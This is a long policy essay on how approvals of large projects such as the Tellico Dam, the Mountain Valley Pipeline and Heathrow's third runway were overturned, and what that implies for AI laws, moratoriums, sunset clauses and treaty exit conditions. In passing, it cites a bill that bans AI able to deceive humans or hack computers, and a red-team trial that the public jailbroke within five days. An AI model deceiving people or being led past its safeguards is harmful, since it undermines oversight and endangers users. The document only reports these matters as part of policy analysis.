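TVA argued that the act did not apply to Tellico because Congress had kept paying for construction every year, even after it learned about the fish. According to ELR's *Tennessee Valley Auth. v. Hill* (1978), the Court disagreed because Section 7 contained no exception for projects already under way, and judges should not assume that Congress has repealed a law merely because it has paid for something the law forbids. Kavanaugh cited the same principle 35 years later, when he held that a lack of new money had not repealed the duty to review Yucca Mountain.

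Justice Lewis Powell dissented, arguing that it was unreasonable to apply a new statute to a dam that was almost finished. His argument has some force, since Congress had given no sign in 1973 that it expected such a result. Still, the Court's ruling left the decision with Congress, which could change the statute. The appeals court's order was to last only until Congress exempted the dam, or the government removed the fish from the endangered list or substantially redefined its habitat.

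### Congress exempts the dam

Congress first responded in 1978 with a general procedure that let a committee of senior officials exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act after weighing their benefits. The Senate passed its version of the bill by 94 votes to 3 and the House by 384 to 12.

In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. One member, the economist Charles Schultze, said that even though the dam was 95% complete, the benefits of finishing it did not justify the remaining cost. Much of the money had gone into land, which would still be valuable without a lake. In 1976 TVA expected to spend $100 million on the whole project, of which only $17.4 million was for the main dam, its spillway and the auxiliary dams.

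Supporters then turned to the annual bill for energy and water projects, to which Representative John Duncan of Tennessee added a clause. It ordered TVA to complete the dam despite the Endangered Species Act "or any other law", in the words of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-69* (1979). According to *Tellico Dam* (1979), by the environmental campaign group League of Conservation Voters, the House approved the clause by voice vote without debate, and most members did not know about it.

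Members of Congress had a chance to reconsider the clause. The Senate removed it on July 17 by 53 votes to 45, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The House later voted 258 to 156 to keep it, and the Senate accepted it on September 10 by 48 to 44. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill on September 25 because a veto would have delayed money for energy and water projects across the country. TVA closed the gates that November.

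The exemption loosened the restrictions on one dam and left the Endangered Species Act in force for every other project. It also bypassed the committee that Congress had created less than a year earlier. The committee had found that finishing the dam made poor economic sense, but Congress passed the exemption in a budget bill that contained money for many legislators' own districts.

### Congress orders the Mountain Valley Pipeline finished

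The Mountain Valley Pipeline carries natural gas 303 miles from West Virginia to Virginia. Federal energy regulators authorized it in 2017, but it also needed permits to cross streams and public forest. Environmental groups repeatedly challenged these permits, and the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, canceled approvals from the Army Corps of Engineers, state regulators and two federal land agencies. By the summer of 2023, the company said the pipeline was about 94% complete.

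That spring Congress had to raise the federal debt limit to prevent a default. The resulting law, the Fiscal Responsibility Act, contained a section on the pipeline as a concession to Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, according to *Supreme Court rules in favor of Mountain Valley Pipeline* (Howe, 2023). The Senate rejected a proposal to remove the section by 69 votes to 30. President Biden signed the law on June 3.

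The Congressional Research Service's *Mountain Valley Pipeline Litigation Tests Congress’s Power to Limit Federal Court Jurisdiction* (2023) quotes the main parts of Section 324. Congress approved every existing federal permit needed to build and start the pipeline, and directed the agencies to maintain them. It also barred all courts from reviewing the permits, including in cases already under way. Anyone who thought Section 324 itself was unconstitutional could sue only in a different appeals court, the D.C. Circuit.

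Opponents argued that Congress was deciding a lawsuit, which is a job for judges. They relied on *United States v. Klein* (1872), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress may not tell a court how to decide a particular case. The government relied on *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018), in which the Court upheld a law ending a dispute over a tribe's land. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Congress may change the law but may not dictate "results under old law". But only three other justices joined his opinion, so it lacked the majority needed to bind later courts.

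If a statute requires an agency to study erosion before issuing a permit, and a court is about to find that the agency did not, Thomas's view is that Congress may exempt the pipeline from the study. But Congress may not keep the requirement and order the court to find that the agency met it. Section 324 is closer to an exemption, because Congress approved the permits regardless of any other law. Opponents understandably thought the distinction mattered little, because Congress wrote the law for one pipeline and they lost either way.

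The Fourth Circuit suspended key approvals on July 10 and 11, after the act had passed. The Supreme Court lifted the suspensions on July 27 without giving reasons. On August 11, in *Appalachian Voices v. United States Department of the Interior* (2023), the Fourth Circuit accepted that it no longer had power to hear the cases. Judge Roger Gregory agreed with the result but warned that, if Section 324 was valid, Congress had found a way "to adjudicate by legislating for particular cases". The pipeline began operating in June 2024, a year after Biden signed the act.

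Congress's approval of the permits probably mattered more than its ban on court review. The Fourth Circuit gave both as grounds for dismissal, but once Congress had approved the permits, a court reviewing them would have had little left to enforce. The ban mainly saved time, because the company did not have to win each argument separately while construction waited.

### Heathrow's third runway in the courts

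Under Britain's Planning Act 2008, a government minister can adopt a national policy statement that settles in principle whether the country needs a large project. The developer must still apply for permission to build. In June 2018 the House of Commons voted 415–119 for a policy statement supporting a third runway at Heathrow, and the transport secretary adopted it the next day.

Friends of the Earth, the environmental group Plan B, and several other opponents challenged the statement. The act required the minister to explain how the statement took account of "Government policy" on climate change. On February 27, 2020, the Court of Appeal held that this policy included Britain's commitment to the Paris Agreement, which the minister had treated as legally irrelevant. The court declared that the statement had no legal effect until the government reviewed it, so Heathrow could not rely on it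 to obtain permission, but the court did not forbid the runway.

The government chose not to appeal, but Heathrow's owner did. On December 16, 2020, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling. It held that "Government policy" meant established policy that ministers had formally published. In June 2018 the government was still considering how to change its climate targets in response to the Paris Agreement, so its general commitment to the agreement did not count as policy. The court also found that the minister had sufficiently considered the agreement by relying on existing climate law and official advice.

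The first ruling tightened the limits on the airport, and the second removed them less than ten months later, both without a vote in Parliament. The runway still did not go ahead, because the pandemic had cut Heathrow's traffic from about 81 million passengers in 2019 to 22 million in 2020. Reviving an approval is not enough if the builder no longer wants to use it. The government endorsed the project again in January 2025 and began reviewing the policy statement that October, but the runway remains unbuilt.

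### Which decisions lasted

The cases do not support a simple ranking of the methods. Refusing to fund a project is formally the easiest to reverse, for example, but the refusal to fund Yucca Mountain has held for 16 years.

| Decision | Method | What would reverse it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, after 2010 | Refusal of money | New funding from Congress | No construction, but the approval remains in law |
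| Super Collider, 1993 | Formal cancellation through the budget | A new project with new funding | Never revived |
| Tellico Dam, 1978 | Court order | An exemption from Congress | Reversed after 15 months |
| Tellico Dam, 1979 | Statute overruling a court | A new law, and draining the reservoir | The dam still operates |
| Mountain Valley Pipeline, 2023 | Statute overruling a court | A new law, and closing the pipeline | The pipeline still operates |
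| Heathrow, February 2020 | Court ruling | An appeal or a new policy statement | Reversed after less than ten months |

When Congress refuses to fund a project, the refusal lasts because the project's supporters have to win every year. They need both chambers and the president, or enough votes to override a veto, while opponents need only one chamber. But Congress can use this power only against projects it pays for. It could not have stopped the privately financed pipeline this way, though it could have weakened the agencies that issued the permits by cutting their funding. A legislature could also leave an AI regulator without staff while keeping the regulator's statute in force.

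Formally canceling a project settled more than leaving it undecided. The collider's workers, contractors and host state knew the project was over and could negotiate over pay, equipment and refunds. The tunnel and the land passed to other owners, and physicists built their next large accelerator in Europe. Congress neither built nor canceled the Yucca Mountain site, so power companies continued to sue and officials delayed the search for another location.

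The court orders were the weakest decisions, partly because they rested on points of law that others could correct. In *TVA v. Hill*, the judges ruled only that a statute prohibited the Tellico Dam, not that the dam was a bad idea. A constitutional ruling would have been harder to escape, since Congress cannot change the Constitution through a budget bill. The orders still had some value. The Tellico order gave officials time to discover that finishing the dam was a poor use of money, although Congress ignored their finding.

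The two statutes that overruled courts lasted mainly because they let the builders finish. Until the Tellico Dam's reservoir began to fill in November 1979, Congress could have reversed itself by passing another law. After that, it would also have had to drain the reservoir. A Senate vote won by a margin of four therefore had a practically permanent effect, while the Supreme Court's order against the dam had left the choice open.

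Congress took that step without knowing whether the snail darter would survive. TVA had moved some of the fish to another river, but scientists could not yet tell whether they would last there. In November 1980, a year after the gates closed, the biologist who had discovered the species found another natural population in a creek on the Tennessee-Georgia border. The government removed the fish from its list of threatened and endangered species in 2022.

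## Where the comparison with large projects holds and where it fails

Approving a dam or power line permits one owner to build on one site, while most approved AI rules restrict every developer above a threshold. This difference limits what legislators can learn about frontier AI from the history of stopped and revived projects.

| Point | Approved project | Approved AI rule | Does the comparison hold? |
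|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the override | One owner's permission to build | Duties on many developers | Well for a license for one model, badly for a general statute |
| Usual direction | Tightening | Loosening, so far | Badly, except for projects that Congress exempted from a law |
| Sunk cost and compensation | Often hundreds of millions of dollars, which courts sometimes protect | Small if a legislature repeals a reporting duty, large if it stops a licensed training run | Partly |
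| Reversibility | A halted plant usually stays halted | A paused training run can restart, but nobody can recall published weights | Badly |
| Speed | The project hardly changes during the dispute | Developers may replace their models several times | Badly |
| People affected without a vote | Customers or neighbors in another state | Users and bystanders in other states and countries | Well, on a larger scale |

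### One permission or a duty on many developers

A license for a single model, which the MONITOR Act would require, would be the closest parallel to a project approval. A regulator would examine one application, one company would rely on the decision, and the public could argue about a specific model as Austrians argued about a specific reactor. No frontier AI law in force today provides for such licenses.

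A large data center is also a close parallel, since it has a site, permits and neighbors. But a vote against one affects AI models only indirectly, because a company that loses its site can train the same model elsewhere. A vote may not even stop the data center from being built. In April 2026, in response to a planned $15 billion campus backed by OpenAI and Oracle, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval before the city offers tax incentives for future projects worth more than $10 million. The result would not necessarily stop the campus, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Wisconsin Town Votes to Restrict Tax Incentives for OpenAI Data Center* (2026).

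A general safety statute such as SB 53 is a much weaker parallel, because repealing it would leave no half-finished structure behind. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment argued that rules about particular models should be part of a broader system covering everything a developer does, including how it protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by insiders. The more closely legislators follow this advice, the less their rules resemble a building permit.

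The direction of the override also differs. Voters who closed reactors tightened the limits on a hazard, while Colorado and New York loosened their AI laws. The Tellico Dam and the Mountain Valley Pipeline are better precedents for a repeal, because Congress lifted legal limits on each project when it was nearly finished. Congress could similarly exempt one nearly complete model from a licensing law, perhaps through a clause in a budget bill that few members would reject over a single model.

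### What a developer could claim if the government stopped its work

An owner who loses a permit halfway through a project can claim a vested right to finish, as the Maine developer did. The owner can also claim compensation for a taking of property, in which case the government can usually stop the work but has to pay.

Suppose a federal law requires a license for each large training run. A company budgets $1 billion for a licensed run, and Congress withdraws all such licenses after the company has spent $400 million. Maine's vested-rights test does not bind Congress, and federal courts usually accept a retroactive economic law that has a rational purpose. The company would therefore probably sue for money, and a court would consider the claim in this order:

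1. **Does the company own property that the halt affects?** It owns its chips, and the Supreme Court held in a 2015 case about raisins that the Takings Clause protects movable property as well as land, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The unfinished weights probably count too. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that trade secrets can protect weights and that the Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. The license is a weaker basis for a claim, especially if its terms let the regulator revoke it.
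2. **Did the halt destroy all economically beneficial use of the property?** If so, the government must normally pay. But the company could use the chips to run other models, and judges disagree about whether this rule covers anything except land.
3. **If some value remains, is it still fair to make the company bear the loss?** Under *Penn Central* (1978), the court weighs the economic impact, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action.

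The company would probably lose at the third step. Its loss would be large, but legislators have openly debated licenses and pauses, so it could hardly claim that a halt was unforeseeable. Stopping a training run for public safety also looks less like a taking than seizing the model for the government's own use would. The company would have a better case if the government had promised in the license that it could finish the run.

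Musser writes mainly about laws that force companies to disclose secrets, and stresses that few precedents exist. Governments need not pay for some takings in an emergency, and states have traditionally had more freedom when they protect public health. Musser also recommends letting companies seek compensation outside federal court, such as through arbitration, which makes a judge less likely to strike down the whole statute.

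A temporary halt would be harder to challenge, at least under the law on land. The Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* describes *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), in which the Court refused compensation for a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe. The justices reasoned that land recovers its value when a ban ends, although they suggested that bans of more than a year deserve special skepticism. A half-trained model might not recover its value, because after 32 months competitors' models would probably be far better, and finishing it might not be worth the electricity. A developer could therefore argue that a pause this long had destroyed its property.

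The owner of a half-built data center would have a stronger case. The law firm Vorys notes that a government may have limited power to halt a project whose right to build vested before a moratorium began. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a North Carolina company that says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after Chatham County confirmed that zoning allowed the project. The company argues that the county's later moratorium cannot remove its right to build.

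In Hill County, Texas, a developer demanded $100 million over a similar moratorium. The commissioners repealed the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) explains that the case also depended on whether Texas counties have the power to impose such a pause. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a court would have awarded, but a claim that large may frighten a small government whatever its merits.

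Compensation law offers no similar protection against loosening overrides, so it makes stopping a dangerous project more expensive than removing a useful safety rule. If California repealed SB 53, the people it protects could not claim payment for the added risk because they have no property right in that protection.

### Restarting a training run and recalling a model

A halted plant tends to stay halted because somebody must pay to keep its equipment and staff ready, as Zwentendorf's owner did for seven years. A training run is easier to resume. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training in case a machine fails, and they can continue from the latest copy when chips and staff are available again. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it said it would resume with more safeguards. A company can lose a lot of money and its lead over competitors because of a mistaken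 pause, but it keeps the model unless the government also orders its deletion.

Publishing a model's weights has the opposite effect. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor use, cut off abusers, add safeguards or withdraw the model. It loses all these powers over any downloaded copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains. The original website can remove the file, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that determined people can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere. Watermarks in the weights can help investigators trace a copy, though *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that users can defeat them with some effort.

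If a legislature repealed a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models and restored it three months later, the restored ban would apply to new models, but any weights published in between would stay in circulation. Publishing weights is more like filling the Tellico reservoir than closing a reactor, but it is harder to undo, because the reservoir's owner could drain it.

Publishing model weights irreversibly also has advantages. *MAIAM* lists private use, independent audits and less dependence on a few companies among the benefits of open weights. A later government could not easily take these benefits away, which matters to people who fear that officials will abuse their control over AI.

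But mistakes become more dangerous as open models improve. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's testing of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk, its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models. The paper concludes that this makes precautions before release even more important.

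An override that forbids publication therefore has to come before the weights are public. A regulator could leave time for an override by approving release in stages, first to selected researchers, then through the developer's servers, and finally as a download. Sacramento's voters similarly gave Rancho Seco a trial period before deciding whether to close it.

### Overrides take longer than new models

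Colorado replaced its first AI act 24 months after the governor signed it. In Maine, about 17 months passed between the vote and the jury's verdict. The planned power line was still essentially the same by then, so evidence from the campaign remained relevant at the trial.

AI models change faster. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Humans can solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored under 1% in March 2026. The record on the standard setup then rose as follows:

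| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The July score comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November score from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize.

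A model's score depends partly on how testers connect it to the games. In July, OpenAI raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 7.8% to 38.3% by letting it keep its reasoning between moves and summarize earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on a similar setup in November, so progress was rapid under either method.

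Puzzle games show how quickly evidence about AI can go out of date, though they do not measure how dangerous a model is. A dispute that began in March 2026 and lasted as long as Maine's would end in August 2027. By then, a finding that the best models could not explore an unfamiliar environment would have been wrong for more than a year.

Some overrides are much faster. Trump revoked Biden's AI order with one signature, and Hill County dropped its moratorium in two weeks, but neither decision involved much study of the rule's effects. Opponents of a particular model could also ask for an order that covers its successors, as the nonprofits suing in San Francisco have done, so that the ruling doesn't apply only to an obsolete model.

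### People who bear the effects but cannot vote

Maine voters delayed a power line at the expense of Massachusetts customers, and votes on data centers can have similar effects outside a town. In Harwood, North Dakota, a few hundred people voted on a measure prompted by a data center intended for Oracle. Thornton and Ford report in *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* that construction had begun about a year before the vote, less than a month after residents learned of the plan. A councilman warned that if the measure passed, the developer might try to remove its site from the town. Harwood would then have lost tax revenue and control over the project, and the data center would still have been next door.

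An AI developer can similarly threaten to move its training out of California. Californians could still use the model and suffer from its misuse, but the state might have less control over how the company builds it. People in other states cannot vote for California's legislators, but they would share the added risk if California loosened a useful rule and might lose the benefits if it wrongly blocked a useful model. A decision by Congress would give them a say but would still exclude people in other countries.

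Competitors can gain from an override too. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that limits on new data centers may raise rents at existing ones. A freeze on new models that left current ones on sale could similarly protect the companies that already have the best models.

### Is AI too unlike construction?

Dams and power lines differ so much from software in reversibility and speed that their history offers few lessons for AI policy on those points. Opposition to a local data center is also weak evidence of how the same people would vote on repealing SB 53. The *National Law Review* article found that voters cared about electricity demand, the size of buildings, tax incentives and their own say in local approvals, and a statute on catastrophic risk raises few of these concerns.

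But some lessons apply to software as well, because they depend on how companies and governments respond to a possible change in the law. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Supreme Court worried that if governments could not afford moratoriums, landowners would hurry to build before officials had finished planning. Under the Maine supreme court's test, a developer that speeds up its work to obtain a vested right does not get one. An AI company that expected a licensing law would have the same reason to finish early, and it could publish its model's weights before the law took effect. Legislators could reduce this incentive by applying the law to models already in training on the day they introduce the bill, though they could not recover weights already published.

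Lawsuits can also affect rules on buildings and software in similar ways. A developer's suit ended Hill County's moratorium, and xAI's suit led to a suspension of Colorado's AI act. In both cases, the government gave way before a judge had decided whether its rule was lawful.

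## Rules with a built-in end: expiry dates, release conditions and treaty exit

Repeals, referendums and lawsuits require someone to challenge a rule after it is adopted. A rule's drafters can also decide in advance when it will end and who may end it. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A release condition keeps a restriction in force until a stated event, such as the adoption of safety standards.

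These clauses change which side has to win a vote. Suppose Congress bans training runs above 10^27 operations, and five years later the Senate is evenly divided about the ban. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so 41 senators can block them. If the ban has a five-year sunset clause, its opponents can block an extension, and it expires. If the ban lasts until Congress repeals it, its supporters can block repeal, and it stays.

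| Form of the rule | If nobody acts | What opponents need to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | It continues | A repeal |
| Statute with a sunset clause | It expires | Enough votes to block renewal |
| Ban until Congress lifts it | It continues | A new statute |
| Ban until a regulator has safety rules in place | It continues | Action by the regulator |

### Should AI laws expire?

The main argument for sunset clauses in AI law is that legislators are regulating a technology they do not yet understand well. An expiry date would force them to reconsider details that go out of date quickly, such as a threshold based on training computation. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that temporary laws suit newly recognized risks, because legislators can act early and decide later with better information. An expiry date can also win votes from members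 who would accept a strict rule for five years but not forever.

Critics reply that a sunset clause favors whoever gains from inaction. If the law restricts AI developers, they only need to block its renewal in one chamber. In March 2004 the US Senate voted 52–47 to extend a ten-year-old ban on certain semiautomatic weapons. But the extension was an amendment to a bill that senators then rejected, and the ban expired that September. Even laws with broad support in both parties can lapse. One that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025.

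*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) adds that developers who expect a limit to expire can spend its last months preparing to expand. They might buy chips and plan large training runs for the day after it ends, so the danger could rise suddenly. Lobbyists would also know when to concentrate their efforts.

A sunset clause can help supporters of regulation if it applies to a rule that loosens restrictions. For example, states would have regained their powers after the proposed three-year freeze on their AI laws unless Congress renewed it. Congress could also make a law less likely to lapse through inaction by guaranteeing a vote on renewal, as it guaranteed one on Nevada's objection to Yucca Mountain. Legislators would still have to review the law, but a simple majority in each chamber could send a renewal to the president.

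### A moratorium that only Congress can lift

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in March 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including half-finished ones, from the day it became law. Its definition of an AI data center includes any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips often need.

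Work could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and do create union jobs;
- affected communities can approve or reject each data center.

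The bill would also require one of those laws to end the moratorium expressly, so the moratorium would continue until Congress decided that its laws were sufficient. Without this requirement, a dispute over whether the conditions had been met would be likely. For example, nobody could prove in advance that a new data center would never raise anyone's electricity bill.

But the list would not bind a later Congress. A majority that wanted more data centers could repeal the moratorium without passing any of the other laws, so the conditions add little legally beyond the ordinary need for a repeal. They matter politically because they set out what the moratorium's supporters want in return for lifting it. They might also make a deal harder, since legislators who agree on safety reviews may disagree about unions or climate policy.

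The bill's export controls have no end date. The Commerce Department would have to ban exports of AI hardware to data centers in countries without comparable laws, and lifting the moratorium at home would not automatically lift that ban.

### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI.

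The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar has no release condition, so only a repeal could end it. Their early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The version they introduced is narrower. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it bans AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

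The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. After the pause, they would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

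The executive branch would therefore largely control when the pause ended. A president could end it sooner by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules, since nobody would have to show that the rules worked, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty. Congress could also prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department. That would keep companies from training new models, whereas cutting a regulator's budget usually gives companies more freedom.

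Ending the pause might free developers less than they expect, because the bill separately bans any system with one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive humans, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, or "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves say current models can automate research and hack into computers. If they are right, the bill would outlaw leading models already in use, and finishing the safety rules would not make them legal.

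Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, so developers would need to know exactly when the pause had ended. Few agencies fill every position, and a researcher should not have to guess whether a department counts as "fully staffed". A formal notice from the department would solve this.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon, given President Trump's opposition to broad controls on AI. Some safety advocates also have doubts. The Alliance for Secure AI, which later joined the San Francisco suit to freeze new models, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly improves itself. It would apply until there was better control of the situation, so it too would need a release condition, and Congress would have to decide who judges whether control has improved.

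### Who would certify "strong public buy-in"?

The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal from October 2025, has the most demanding release conditions of the three proposals. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition has been met. Its signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

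| Proposal | What would end the restriction | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Qualifying laws, one of which expressly ends it | Congress, normally with the president |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | A fully staffed department with safety rules | The executive, with money from Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, ban | Nothing short of repeal | Congress, normally with the president |
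| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Not specified |

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI policy, objected that nobody could turn the statement into a workable policy. He asked how scientists could show that a superintelligence was safe without building one. He argued that if governments let some group build it during the ban, they would create a dangerous monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

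Defenders replied that a short public statement can set a goal and leave the details to later negotiations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have since supplied many of those details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, whose draft treaty describes how such a ban could work. The draft treaty answers the charge that the statement cannot become policy, but not the worry about a monopoly. One of its conditions for ending the treaty, as quoted by Finke, is a "globally-monitored AI development project", which Finke warns could become powerful compared with any single country.

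Public buy-in is harder to define than scientific consensus. A government could commission a poll, but the result might depend on the wording, as it did in polls on California's SB 1047. A referendum would give a clearer answer, but the United States has no procedure for a national one. A vote in Congress would be simplest, but a condition that a bare majority could meet would add nothing to the ordinary power of repeal. Congress could require two-thirds of each chamber, or approval both before and after an election, although a later Congress might drop either requirement.

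The statement also leaves open whose approval counts. Superintelligence built in California would affect people everywhere, and Finke notes that most countries have little polling on limits to AI. Chinese citizens could not vote freely on the question. An international agreement would probably have to rely on each government's account of what its public wants, which would make the condition much weaker than it sounds.

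### What could end a treaty on frontier AI

Finke examines the problem for a treaty that limits how much computation developers can use to train a model. NATO members and China would sign it, while some weaker AI powers might stay outside. Finke assumes that no signatory could remotely shut down another's chips, so countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If a release condition, which Finke calls a relaxation condition, were met, the limit would rise, and a high enough limit would in effect end the treaty.

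Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. **Accuracy:** does the condition show that the risks are under control, even if companies try to meet it artificially?
2. **Preservation of sovereignty:** can a country leave if its view of the risks changes?
3. **Verifiability:** can everyone agree on whether the condition has been met?
4. **Precedent:** has something similar worked in earlier treaties?

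| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
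| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but the passing of a date is no evidence that AI has become safer. A year without incidents is slightly better evidence, but it would show little about how the most powerful systems would behave, because the treaty would keep them from existing. A government that wanted to keep the treaty could also cause an incident deliberately.

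Progress in safety is the only condition that Finke grades high for accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to measure it well. A council of experts might certify that researchers had solved certain problems, but governments could disagree with it about which risks matter. Test results can also be misleading. In one trial that Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get an AI system to produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had relied on the earlier trial would have raised its limit too soon.

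Finke therefore recommends deciding on the conditions later. The treaty would last five years, and a new international organization would use that time to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The parties would have to accept them. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or let it end.

This plan gives governments time to learn, but it has the weakness of a sunset clause. If the United States and China reach the end of the fifth year without agreeing on conditions, and only China wants an extension, the treaty ends even if neither country's scientists think the risks are under control. A country that expected to win an AI race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the next phase if unanimity seems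 unlikely, but a powerful country might refuse to join on those terms.

A country could also withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data center for them. The fastest frontier data center built so far took about four months, so a signatory with a longer notice period might fall behind before it could respond. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

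### How countries have left earlier treaties

None of the treaties Finke surveys has a condition that ends it once its purpose is achieved. Their exit clauses mostly deal with countries that want to leave before then.

| Treaty | Planned duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until a country gave two years' notice | Japan gave notice, which ended the treaty |
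| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many countries do not recognize |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Nobody has withdrawn, but Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | No end date | Nobody has withdrawn |
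| New START, on nuclear weapons, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty has expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | The United States withdrew, rejoined and withdrew again |

Finke uses the ozone convention as a model for settling important terms later. The convention committed countries mainly to research, and they agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses this order for AI, setting limits at the start and release conditions later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

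A treaty without an exit clause would not be permanent. Under the general law of treaties, the parties can end a treaty at any time if they all agree. A country may also be able to leave after an unforeseen, fundamental change in circumstances, if the original circumstances were an essential reason for joining and the change radically transforms its remaining duties. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden chance to overtake the signatories might qualify.

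In the United States, the decision to leave would probably belong to the president. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). George W. Bush later left the missile treaty without a vote in Congress. But if Congress had also written the AI limits into a statute, American developers would still have to obey them after the president withdrew.

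### A treaty with no fixed end

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to impose a halt until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict research on better algorithms, because developers could otherwise make models more capable without more computation.

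The United States and China would lead an Executive Council that governs the treaty. A small group could change the thresholds more easily, but other countries would have less influence over when the halt ended. According to Finke, the conditions for lifting the halt include strong protection against misuse and expert consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work.

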